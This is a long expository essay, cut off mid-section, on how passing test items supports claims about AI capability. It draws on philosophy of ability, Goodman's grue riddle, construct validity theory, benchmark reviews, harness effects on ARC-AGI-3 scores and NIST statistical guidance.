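# Passing similar test items as evidence of capability in AI evaluation

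## What it means to say that a model can do something

Laboratories, government institutes and customers find out what an AI system can do mostly by testing it. They collect some problems, run the system on them, count the successes, and then claim something much broader, such as that the system can summarise contracts, translate from Korean, or find security holes in software. Such a claim covers thousands or millions of cases beyond the few hundred tested, most of which nobody has tried and some of which do not exist yet.

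The move from the count to the claim is an inference with four steps:

1. The model passed these items.
2. The items represent the cases that the claim is about.
3. The passes came from the capability and not from something else.
4. So the model has the capability.

Suppose a software company maintains twenty Python projects and wants to know whether a language model can fix the bugs its users report. Its evaluator picks 200 old bug reports, ten from each project, and gives the model each report along with the code as it was when the report came in. Each report has automatic checks that fail on the old code and succeed on properly repaired code. The model's patch passes if all the checks succeed. The model passes on 170 of the 200 reports.

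Each report, with its code and checks, is an *item*, meaning one test case with a rule for judging the response. The 200 items, plus the rule that the score is the share of passes, make up a *benchmark*. The *target domain* is every case the claim covers, tested or not. Here, that is every bug that users will report in these repositories. A *held-out item* is one that the evaluator has kept from the model and its developers until the test. Old bug reports from public repositories often don't qualify, because the real fix may be in the model's training data. The *background conditions* are the circumstances of the test: the wording of the prompt, how much time and text the model may use, the settings that control how random its output is, and the *harness*, which is the software that feeds it items and gives it tools and memory. A *capability* is what the model can do reliably across a target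 domain under stated conditions, rather than what it did once.

The evaluator observes only step 1. Step 2 fails if the old reports concern one-line mistakes and next year's concern crashes that involve six files. Step 3 fails if the model was reciting published fixes. Step 4 poses a separate problem because it is not obvious what it means to have a capability.

### Three requirements

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that people in machine learning talk about capabilities constantly but have hardly examined what they are. They begin with a deliberately bad procedure, the "naive evaluation protocol". The evaluator decides what counts as doing the task, writes one item, fixes one set of background conditions and runs the model. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if it passes and lacks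 it if it fails.

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who is supposed to be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed. To credit him with the ability, we would want him to get it right over a range of vases. This is the requirement of **reliability**. Other things equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token (the word fragments that language models read and write) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real model has written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce one particular 50-token bug fix with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰, but nobody wants to say that this nonzero probability means UNIFORM can fix bugs.

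Testing on many vases removes the luck, but Kevin might do badly on all of them because the room is dark, even though he still has the skill. The second requirement is therefore to distinguish **competence**, which is having an ability, from **performance**, which is displaying it successfully. This distinction is pressing for language models because their scores vary so much with background conditions. Worked examples in the prompt can raise a score, and so can a request to reason step by step. An adversarial prompt can draw out answers that the model otherwise refuses to give. None of these changes the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin likewise reject the idea that a fair comparison of two models must use identical conditions, since the same prompt may hamper one model more than the other.

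Saying that a model can do something requires deciding what counts as part of the model and what counts as its conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which maps a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token, and they treat everything else as background. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest as a rule of thumb that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. If the software company will only ever run the model inside one harness, it makes sense for its claim to be about the model and harness together.

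The last requirement is **non-coincidence**. Suppose Kevin does well on a long series of vases in good light. He may have done so without being able to spot a forgery, either because he has seen these vases before and remembers their labels, or because he is sorting battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the fakes. A model can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested. If a user tells it to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, its correct reply is not evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an early language model long since superseded. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by applying crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score dropped when researchers wrote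 sentences on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

If Kevin's shortcut led him to the right verdict on every Ming vase there is, Harding and Sharadin would still say he has the ability and exercises it through a shortcut. A shortcut counts against him only if it would fail in some possible case. Step 3 therefore depends partly on the target domain, and an evaluator cannot settle it by deciding that memory or rules of thumb are cheating.

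*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a stated theory of capability, describes models from educational testing that treat capability as a set of skills, each present or absent. A test-taker with the skills that an item requires passes with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. One without them passes with probability *g*, the chance of getting the item right some other way. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the skills are present by (1 − *s*)/*g*. Guessing almost never works for a bug fix, so *g* is small. If *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.02, one pass multiplies the odds by 45. But if the published fix was in the training data, a model without the skills might also pass nine times in ten. In that case *g* would be 0.9, the factor would be 1, and a pass would not change the odds.

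### The conditional analysis

On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across items for that task. They suspect that most practitioners have this analysis in mind. It meets the first two requirements, because "reliably" rules out lucky guesses and "some set of background conditions" allows for the dark room, but it doesn't address Kevin's memory.

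So they add a condition. Under their *conditional analysis of model abilities*, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across items when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They describe a model whose output is directed at the task as "trying", whether or not it tries in the human sense. A model can try and fail, and it can also succeed without trying, as when it says 57 because someone told it to. To find out which outputs are directed at the task, they mainly propose changing the input and checking whether the output changes when it should and only then.

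To apply the definition, an evaluator writes many items, runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that is not an attempt at the task, and measures the success rate on the rest. If that rate is reliably high under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability.

Excluding recited fixes and non-attempts from the bug-fixing test can raise or lower the pass rate. If 30 of the 170 passes were recited and 10 of the 30 failures were refusals or empty replies, 140 passes remain out of 160, or 87.5%, slightly above the raw 85%. If instead 150 of the passes were recited and all 30 failures were real attempts, 20 passes remain out of 50, or 40%. Harding and Sharadin also warn that the verdict becomes less trustworthy as the discarded share grows, and they are wary of crediting a model with an ability that it tries to exercise on only a narrow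 range of items.

The method is easiest to abuse when the evaluator discards non-attempts, because an evaluator who wants a high figure can call every embarrassing output a non-attempt. Harding and Sharadin require evaluators to register their test for identifying attempts beforehand, which helps. But a refusal is useless to a company using the model, whatever the reason for it, so the company will want to know how often the model tries as well as how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting both rates when actual use is the concern.

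It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Success under one set of conditions establishes the ability, but a model lacks it only if it would fail under every set, and an evaluator tries only some of them. If the model had fixed 20 bugs out of 200, the company could conclude that it does badly with this prompt and this harness. The company could not conclude that the model *cannot* fix the bugs until someone had searched seriously for better conditions.

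Harding and Sharadin concede one counterexample to the conditional analysis. Developers train models on human ratings so that they refuse harmful requests. On the analysis, this usually leaves the ability to comply intact, because the model tries less often but would still succeed if it tried. But if training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value here. If the analysis needs repair, they would add that some action leading to the result must be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model assigns to the outputs that would carry out the action.

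They also allow narrower claims. If an auctioneer employs Kevin to inspect only vases he has already seen, Kevin can detect forgeries in that job but nowhere else. Similarly, a model that has memorised every case it will meet can handle those cases but no others. That isn't enough for the bug-fixing company, because next year's bugs will be new.

Other writers on evaluation have begun to use this account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the "would reliably succeed if it tried" definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

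### Other accounts of ability

Harding and Sharadin adapted an old idea about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), in its 2025 revision, gives the classical conditional analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Philosophers have known for decades that this fails in both directions. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss a woman in a coma who would raise her arm if she tried, because she could only try if she were awake. The perfectly trained model that never attempts hate speech is a case of the same kind. In the other direction, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, which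 makes the conditional false, though she surely has the ability. Taken strictly, the classical analysis makes each test item evidence about that item alone, because a pass or a miss confirms or refutes the conditional only for that occasion. Harding and Sharadin require success to be reliable, so a single miss does not show that the golfer lacks the ability.

A rival family of views equates ability with possibility, so that someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one possible situation of the right sort. On these views, a single pass under the relevant conditions is enough to show ability. Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. He also pointed out that he could pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack on request, but could not pick a red one on request, or a black one. Control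 seems to be missing in both cases. Mandelkern describes the underlying conflict. It is natural to think that doing something shows that one is able to do it, and equally natural to think that ability requires control, which a fluke lacks.

Jaster's account in *Agents' Abilities* (2020) is the closest to what evaluators actually do. On her view, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do the thing. She calls this proportion the *modal success rate* and distinguishes it from the agent's *track record*, the proportion of actual attempts that succeed. The ability consists in the modal success rate, and the track record is only evidence for it. The company's 170 out of 200 is a track record. It supports a claim about the modal success rate to the extent that the 200 attempts resemble the relevant possible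 ones, which restates step 2 of the inference. Jaster adds that context determines both which situations are relevant and how high a proportion is sufficient, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the model "can fix bugs". Applying the view to a language model requires a substitute for intention, and the obvious candidate is directedness at the task.

Researchers disagree about whether a single proportion is the right measure. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) objects to measuring how fallible an ability is by the share of attempts that fail. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert separates the range of circumstances in which an act is available at all from local control, which distinguishes exercising an ability from being lucky. In the bug-fixing example, a model that fixes every bug in seventeen repositories and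 none in the other three scores 85%, and so does a model that fixes most of the bugs in every repository but misses a few in each. An evaluator should care about this difference because the company would deploy the two models quite differently.

Two further accounts explain abilities in terms of potentialities or options rather than success rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Barbara Vetter treats abilities as potentialities, which things have in themselves and which are more basic than facts about possible situations. If a thing does something, it had the potentiality to do it, so one pass proves that a model has the potentiality, but something more has to explain why flukes do not amount to abilities. John Maier starts from options, the acts open to an agent at a given moment, and identifies a general ability with a pattern of options. On his view, a passed item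 is evidence about the model's options at one moment, and evidence about the pattern requires passes on varied occasions.

### Four readings of "can"

Much of the disagreement about test results arises because people don't specify how often a model has to succeed before it "can" do the task. "Can" has at least four readings, and the same evidence bears on each very differently.

| "The model can fix these bugs" means that it does so | What supports it | What refutes it |
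|---|---|---|
| at least once | one pass | no number of failures, though many failures make a high rate unlikely |
| usually | passes on clearly more than half of a representative set of items | a rate clearly below half on such a set |
| at a stated rate, say 85% | a rate at or above the figure on a representative set, with a margin for chance | a rate clearly below the figure |
| always | a test of every case, or a proof | one failure |

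The company's result proves the first claim and disproves the last. It supports the two in between only if the 200 reports are representative of future bugs, and even then the number of items limits how precise those claims can be. Held-out items matter most for these two claims, because a model can legitimately pass on an old bug by reciting a known fix, without giving any evidence that it can fix a new one.

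The appropriate meaning of "can" depends on the consequences of success and failure. If programmers review every patch, a model that usually succeeds may save them a good deal of work. If patches go live without review, the company needs a stated success rate and probably needs the model to almost always avoid the worst errors, such as deleting customer data.

For harmful capabilities, the first reading may be enough. Harding and Sharadin note that we may worry if a model produces hate speech in *any* situation, so the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. Taken literally, this standard would mean that UNIFORM has the capability too. The sensible version requires the model to produce the output at least once in as many attempts as someone could actually make, and a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰ is too low to meet that requirement.

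A success rate of one in a hundred can still matter. Suppose a model writes working malware in 1% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Someone who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who runs 50 items once each has a 61% chance of seeing no successes, and might well report that the model cannot write working malware. The low rate protects people only where failures set the user back or are hard to recognise. A programmer can run a piece of malware and see at once whether it works, so he can easily discard 299 failures. A person following a faulty laboratory protocol may spend months before discovering the fault.

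Non-coincidence also matters less here. Instructions for a weapon are as dangerous when a model recites them from its training data as when it works them out, even though reciting them is poor evidence that it could design a different weapon. Harding and Sharadin allow for this when they say that the looser sense of "can", in which a model was able to do whatever it did, might matter in deciding where to deploy it. An evaluator looking for such harms therefore has reason to count the recited passes that the software company would throw out, and to try the most effective prompts and tools an attacker could find.

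## Stating the claim and the cases it covers

A reading of "can" specifies how often a model has to succeed, but not on which cases. "The model usually fixes bugs" could be about the twenty projects the software company maintains, Python code generally, or all software, and 170 passes out of 200 look equally good under each description. The evaluator should write down the target domain before choosing items.

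An evaluator has to say which cases a claim covers before drawing a representative sample of them. Stating the cases before testing also prevents the evaluator from fitting the domain to the results. Suppose a model fixes 85% of bugs in each of twenty projects, and the evaluator tests it on ten bug reports per project. The model has a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of a perfect score on any one project, so about four of the twenty will show ten out of ten by luck. An evaluator who picks the domain after seeing these scores can claim that the model never fails on those four projects. If most of the failures happen to be crashes, the evaluator can instead claim that the model fixes "bugs other than crashes". That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on new reports.

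*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the same order. It starts with defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running the tests and analysing the results.

### Goodman's riddle

Writing the domain down early does not make the passes support it, because the same passes fit many domains. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word:

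1. Pick some future time *t*. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
3. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. Each one is an instance of "all emeralds are green" and also of "all emeralds are grue".
4. If a generalisation gains its support simply from having instances, the two generalisations have equal support.
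5. But they disagree about any emerald that people first examine after *t*. One predicts that it will be green and the other that it will be blue.
6. Nobody thinks the two predictions are equally reasonable, so having instances cannot be all there is to support.

A *projection* is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman called predicates that support such inferences, like "green", *projectible*. His riddle is to explain what separates them from predicates like "grue".

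One objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to that person "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) also considers restrictions on how we may define a predicate, and the idea that grue is not a natural property.

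Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI tests. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the text needed to answer it. The passes fit "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions with the text supplied", and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions agree on every scored item, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current authorities, compare them and write a memo with citations, which the test did not require. Reynolds points out that more questions written under the same narrow rule may not distinguish between any of the descriptions.

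Suppose all 200 bug reports concern faults within a single file. On a broad hypothesis, the model fixes 85% of both single-file and multi-file bugs. On a narrow one, it fixes 85% of single-file bugs but only 20% of multi-file bugs. Both hypotheses give every observed result the same probability, so the results leave the odds between them unchanged, as would 20,000 more single-file reports. If the model were also given ten multi-file bugs and fixed eight, the odds in favour of the broad hypothesis would rise by a factor of (0.85⁸ × 0.15²)/(0.2⁸ × 0.8²), or about 3,700. But the evaluator will think to include those ten only after thinking of the narrow hypothesis, so it is worth writing the rival descriptions next to the target domain.

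Reynolds says that evaluators don't literally invent predicates with dates in them, but ordinary testing has a case much like grue. A model that reproduces published fixes succeeds on bugs fixed before the end of its training data and fails on later ones.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer to the riddle was *entrenchment*. People have projected "green" many times but never "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman says to prefer the one whose predicate has the better record of past projection.

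This describes fairly well what people do, but it is less clear that it justifies the practice. Long use of a word does not by itself show that the next case will fit it. It also offers little help with new predicates, which have no record of use, although scientists introduce them all the time and sometimes should.

The problem is worse for AI because the long record of successful use behind a term like "legal reasoning" comes from people, such as law students. A student who answers exam questions well can usually also look up a statute and notice that it has changed. Nobody has a comparable record for language models, which may have one skill without the other. Relying on entrenchment therefore leads an evaluator to prefer the broad human term in exactly the cases where they should doubt it.

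Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient and notes that other accounts give more weight to background theory and causal structure. He draws a more modest lesson from the riddle, that evaluators must state the rule they use to extend a result to new cases. He also insists that projectibility is a property of a particular inference, not of a benchmark. The same score may support a claim about further questions from the same template but give almost no support to a claim about professional work.

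### Rival accounts of construct validity

An evaluator could in principle list the cases covered by the claim that a model "fixes the bugs that users report in these twenty projects", but no such list defines "reasons well". Psychologists call an attribute like reasoning, which nobody observes directly, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what is needed to establish it.

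Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations between constructs and observable results. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, turns this into a procedure for language models, with reasoning as the example:

1. Write down the network before building any test. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition. It has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and one general factor at the top.
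2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. Its items should represent the task, its scores should agree with those from an independent benchmark of the same task, and they should predict any real outcome for which people use them.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for each capability, and compare the scores across many models. Reasoning should rise with working memory, which the theory ties to it, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence, which the theory treats as distinct.
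4. Where the scores contradict the network, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben acknowledges that the last step has no set procedure. If models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the reasoning benchmark may be bad, or the human theory may not fit language models. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers are still learning to validate their tests. This default is risky because researchers who keep revising benchmarks until models show the human pattern will never discover that models lack it.

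The comparison across models also needs care, because a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at others. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a stated set of unobserved quantities can account for the correlations between scores. They found that the structures people assume when they report such scores understate how strongly the benchmarks are related. If nearly all benchmarks rise together, a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory is weak evidence for the network, and most of the evidence has to come from testing predictions that two things are unrelated.

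Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane located validity somewhere else. On their *argument-based* view, a test is not valid in itself. What can be valid is a particular interpretation or use of its scores, and the person who proposes it has to set out each inference from score to conclusion and support the assumptions behind it. In machine learning, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask the evaluator to define the intended inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against them, and then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports. They break large inferences into standard parts, including these:

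| Inference | Conditions that would support it |
|---|---|
| From the score to performance on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
| From there to other benchmarks for the same task | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under others |
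| From there to the task in general | The benchmark captures the essential parts of the task, the data represent its kinds of case, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| From there to a decision | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka try this out on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. But when a team collected new photographs by the original method in 2019, models did 11% to 14% worse on them. The models kept roughly the same order, and newer datasets built as alternatives to ImageNet also show lower scores and stable rankings. The scoring rule was also generous, since it accepted any answer with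 the right label among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Claims about which models are better are enough for tracking progress, but they wouldn't help the software company, which needs to know how many patches will fail.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account sets the most demanding standard. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. For language models, this would require finding something inside the model that is its reasoning ability. Freiesleben notes that research on model internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, so the account cannot yet support claims about broad capabilities.

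He objects that the argument-based view gives people a way to defend an inference about reasoning but no definition of "reasoning". This matters because readers will understand the word as they would if it described a person, and expect the related abilities too. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

Reynolds replies that one can use Kane's framework without defining the construct. He uses it only to lay out a proposed inference and its assumptions, and he doesn't infer from scores that a model can reason. He agrees that anyone who makes that inference needs the network, or evidence about the process or causes behind the answers. But even a well-supported conclusion that a model can reason wouldn't establish whether lawyers catch the errors of a product built on it.

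Freiesleben and Reynolds disagree less than they first appear to, and which account an evaluator needs depends on the claim. The bug-fixing claim defines success by a set of cases and a set of checks, so the company doesn't need a theory of programming ability. To claim that the model "understands our code", the company would have to explain what else a system that understands code should be able to do, and test that too. It is often better to avoid a word like "understands" and make the narrower claim.

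### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmark papers don't state their claim and the cases it covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human judgements on 50 papers, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored responses and what its creators concluded.

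| Weakness | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| No definition of the thing measured | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | about 37% |
| Items taken at least partly from whatever data was easy to get | 39.3% |
| No complete real-world tasks | more than 90% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 46.6% |

Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Going by the first two rows, only about four in ten benchmarks came with a definition that most researchers would accept. Random sampling was used for at least some items in 17.1% of benchmarks.

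These figures are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out everything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. A benchmark may also measure the right thing even if its creators never explain why it does.

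Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon, including what it excludes, and measure any components separately.
- Control for other skills that affect the score, such as producing a required output format.
- Sample items so that they represent the whole task.
- When reusing older data, explain its limitations and what has changed.
- Check whether items have leaked into training data, and keep some held out.
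- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question.
- Justify the choice of tasks and scoring as a measure of the phenomenon.

Two examples from Bean and colleagues show why evaluators need to define a capability before choosing items to test it. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from them cannot distinguish a general ability to solve competition problems from an ability to solve only those with convenient numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when people use it to support claims about "logical reasoning".

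### Naming the system and the harness

A claim can have a clear domain and still be ambiguous about what passed the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

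The difference comes mostly from the harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, and the full results separate the two effects:

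| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, scores in the two harnesses differ by about 36 to 80 percentage points. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the other. The claim "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%" is therefore incomplete without both the harness and the effort setting.

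ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from all providers under the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Harding and Sharadin count success under some set of conditions as enough for capability, so on their analysis the 99.9% is better evidence of what the model can do. The 62.7% is more relevant to a customer whose own software discards the model's reasoning after each request. Neither score shows much about performance far beyond the games, which ARC Prize describes as having fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

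People who leave the harness out of the claim can get comparisons badly wrong. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that the news site had published the same comparison without saying so. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's explanation is that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. This is plausible, though OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure and recommends that everyone compare models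 using these settings.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Even with the system fixed, "85% accuracy" can refer to two quantities. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

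A model's output is partly random, so the model has some probability *pᵢ* of passing item *i*. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *pᵢ* over the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the whole population that those items represent. The best estimate of both is often the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose the model always fixes the same 170 of 200 bugs and fails on the other 30. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 85%, and running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain, because another 200 bugs might have been easier or harder. If the 200 are a random sample, the standard error of the generalized accuracy estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 80% to 90%.

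According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, evaluators often don't specify which accuracy they mean. The usual standard error calculated above suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be significantly better than another on the benchmark without being significantly better on the wider population of test items.

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can estimate a difficulty for each item and an underlying ability for each system. These regressions give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy when their assumptions hold. The team tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found differences that average scores hide. The language models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether an argument is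 logically valid. Results varied more from one question to another on the table questions, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic questions. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator needs new questions in the first case and can gain more from repeated attempts in the second.

The definition of generalized accuracy depends heavily on what "similar" means. The interval from 80% to 90% accounts for luck in which reports the evaluator drew from a given population, but not for the possibility, illustrated by Goodman's riddle, that next year's bugs will belong to a different population.

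### The claim record

To check whether separate studies concern the same thing, Reynolds describes each by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The same five fields work for a single claim. In the bug-fixing case, the evaluator completes the record before choosing any of the 200 reports, and states a success rate so that the results can count against the claim:

| Field | Entry |
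|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model in version 3 of the company's harness, with no human editing of the patch |
| Population of cases | Every report from a user of the twenty projects that a maintainer confirms as a bug, whether the fault lies in one file or several. Feature requests and duplicates fall outside it. Each report counts once, so busy projects count for more than quiet ones |
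| Conditions | The model receives the report as the user wrote it and the code as it stood at that moment. It has the standard prompt and sampling settings, no internet access, 30 minutes, a budget of two million tokens, and one attempt |
| Measure of success | The patch passes the project's existing checks and new ones that a maintainer writes without seeing it. Refusals, empty replies and timeouts are failures. The claim is that the model succeeds on at least 80% of reports |
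| Period | Reports that arrive between 1 January and 31 December 2027. The claim lapses earlier if the company changes the model or the harness |

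## Specifying when two tasks are similar

The claim record covers bugs that users will report in 2027, but the evaluator can test only on old reports. Passing those tests supports the claim to the extent that the old and new bugs are similar, so the evaluator has to say what "similar" means.

Any two things are similar in some respect. Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until the speaker says how they are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

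Counting shared properties doesn't solve this problem. If every possible group of the 200 bug reports counts as a property, there are 2²⁰⁰ properties, and any two reports share 2¹⁹⁸ of them, so reports of two nearly identical crashes count as no more alike than reports of a crash and a spelling mistake.

Two cases are *relevantly similar* if they are alike in the respects that determine whether success on one is evidence of success on the other.

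The psychologist Amos Tversky gave a formula for similarity in 1977 that makes the choice of respects explicit. If *X* and *Y* are the sets of features of two things, then

similarity of *x* to *y* = *w*·*f*(shared features) − *α*·*f*(features of *x* only) − *β*·*f*(features of *y* only)

where *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and *w*, *α* and *β* are weights. Because *α* and *β* can differ, *x* may be more similar to *y* than *y* is to *x*. Tversky's subjects rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Their judgements also depended on what else was on offer. Asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, they most often chose Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland they most often chose Hungary.

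Evidence from test items can also be stronger in one direction. Solving a hard equation is good evidence that a model can solve an easy one, but the reverse doesn't hold. Tversky's formula doesn't specify which features to count or how to weight them, and evaluators have at least five ways of deciding.

### The same template

A template is a text with gaps, plus a rule for filling the gaps and working out the correct answer. For example, "[Name] buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c* pencils. How many are left?" has the answer *ab* − *c*. For bug fixing, a script can take working code, change a "less than" to a "less than or equal to", and keep the result as an item if the change makes one of the project's checks fail. Under this specification, two items are similar if the same rule could have generated both.

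The main advantage of a template is that it defines the population of items exactly. With 100 names, 49 values each for *a* and *b*, and four values for *c*, the pencil template generates 960,400 items. An evaluator can draw from them at random, so there is no need to argue separately that the sample represents the population.

Items generated by the same rule can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a template asks for *n* separate sums, and a model passes an item only if it gets every sum right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, passes 95% of items with one sum, 60% of items with ten and 8% of items with fifty. Even changes that leave the arithmetic the same may affect scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems,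 shifted scores drastically. Those studies mostly tested models that have since been replaced, but they show that an evaluator has to check whether a change is harmless.

The population may also be defined exactly but be useless. A model that repairs every "less than" sign altered by a script has shown that it can fix scripted one-character faults, but the faults users report come from programmers misunderstanding something.

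### Close wording

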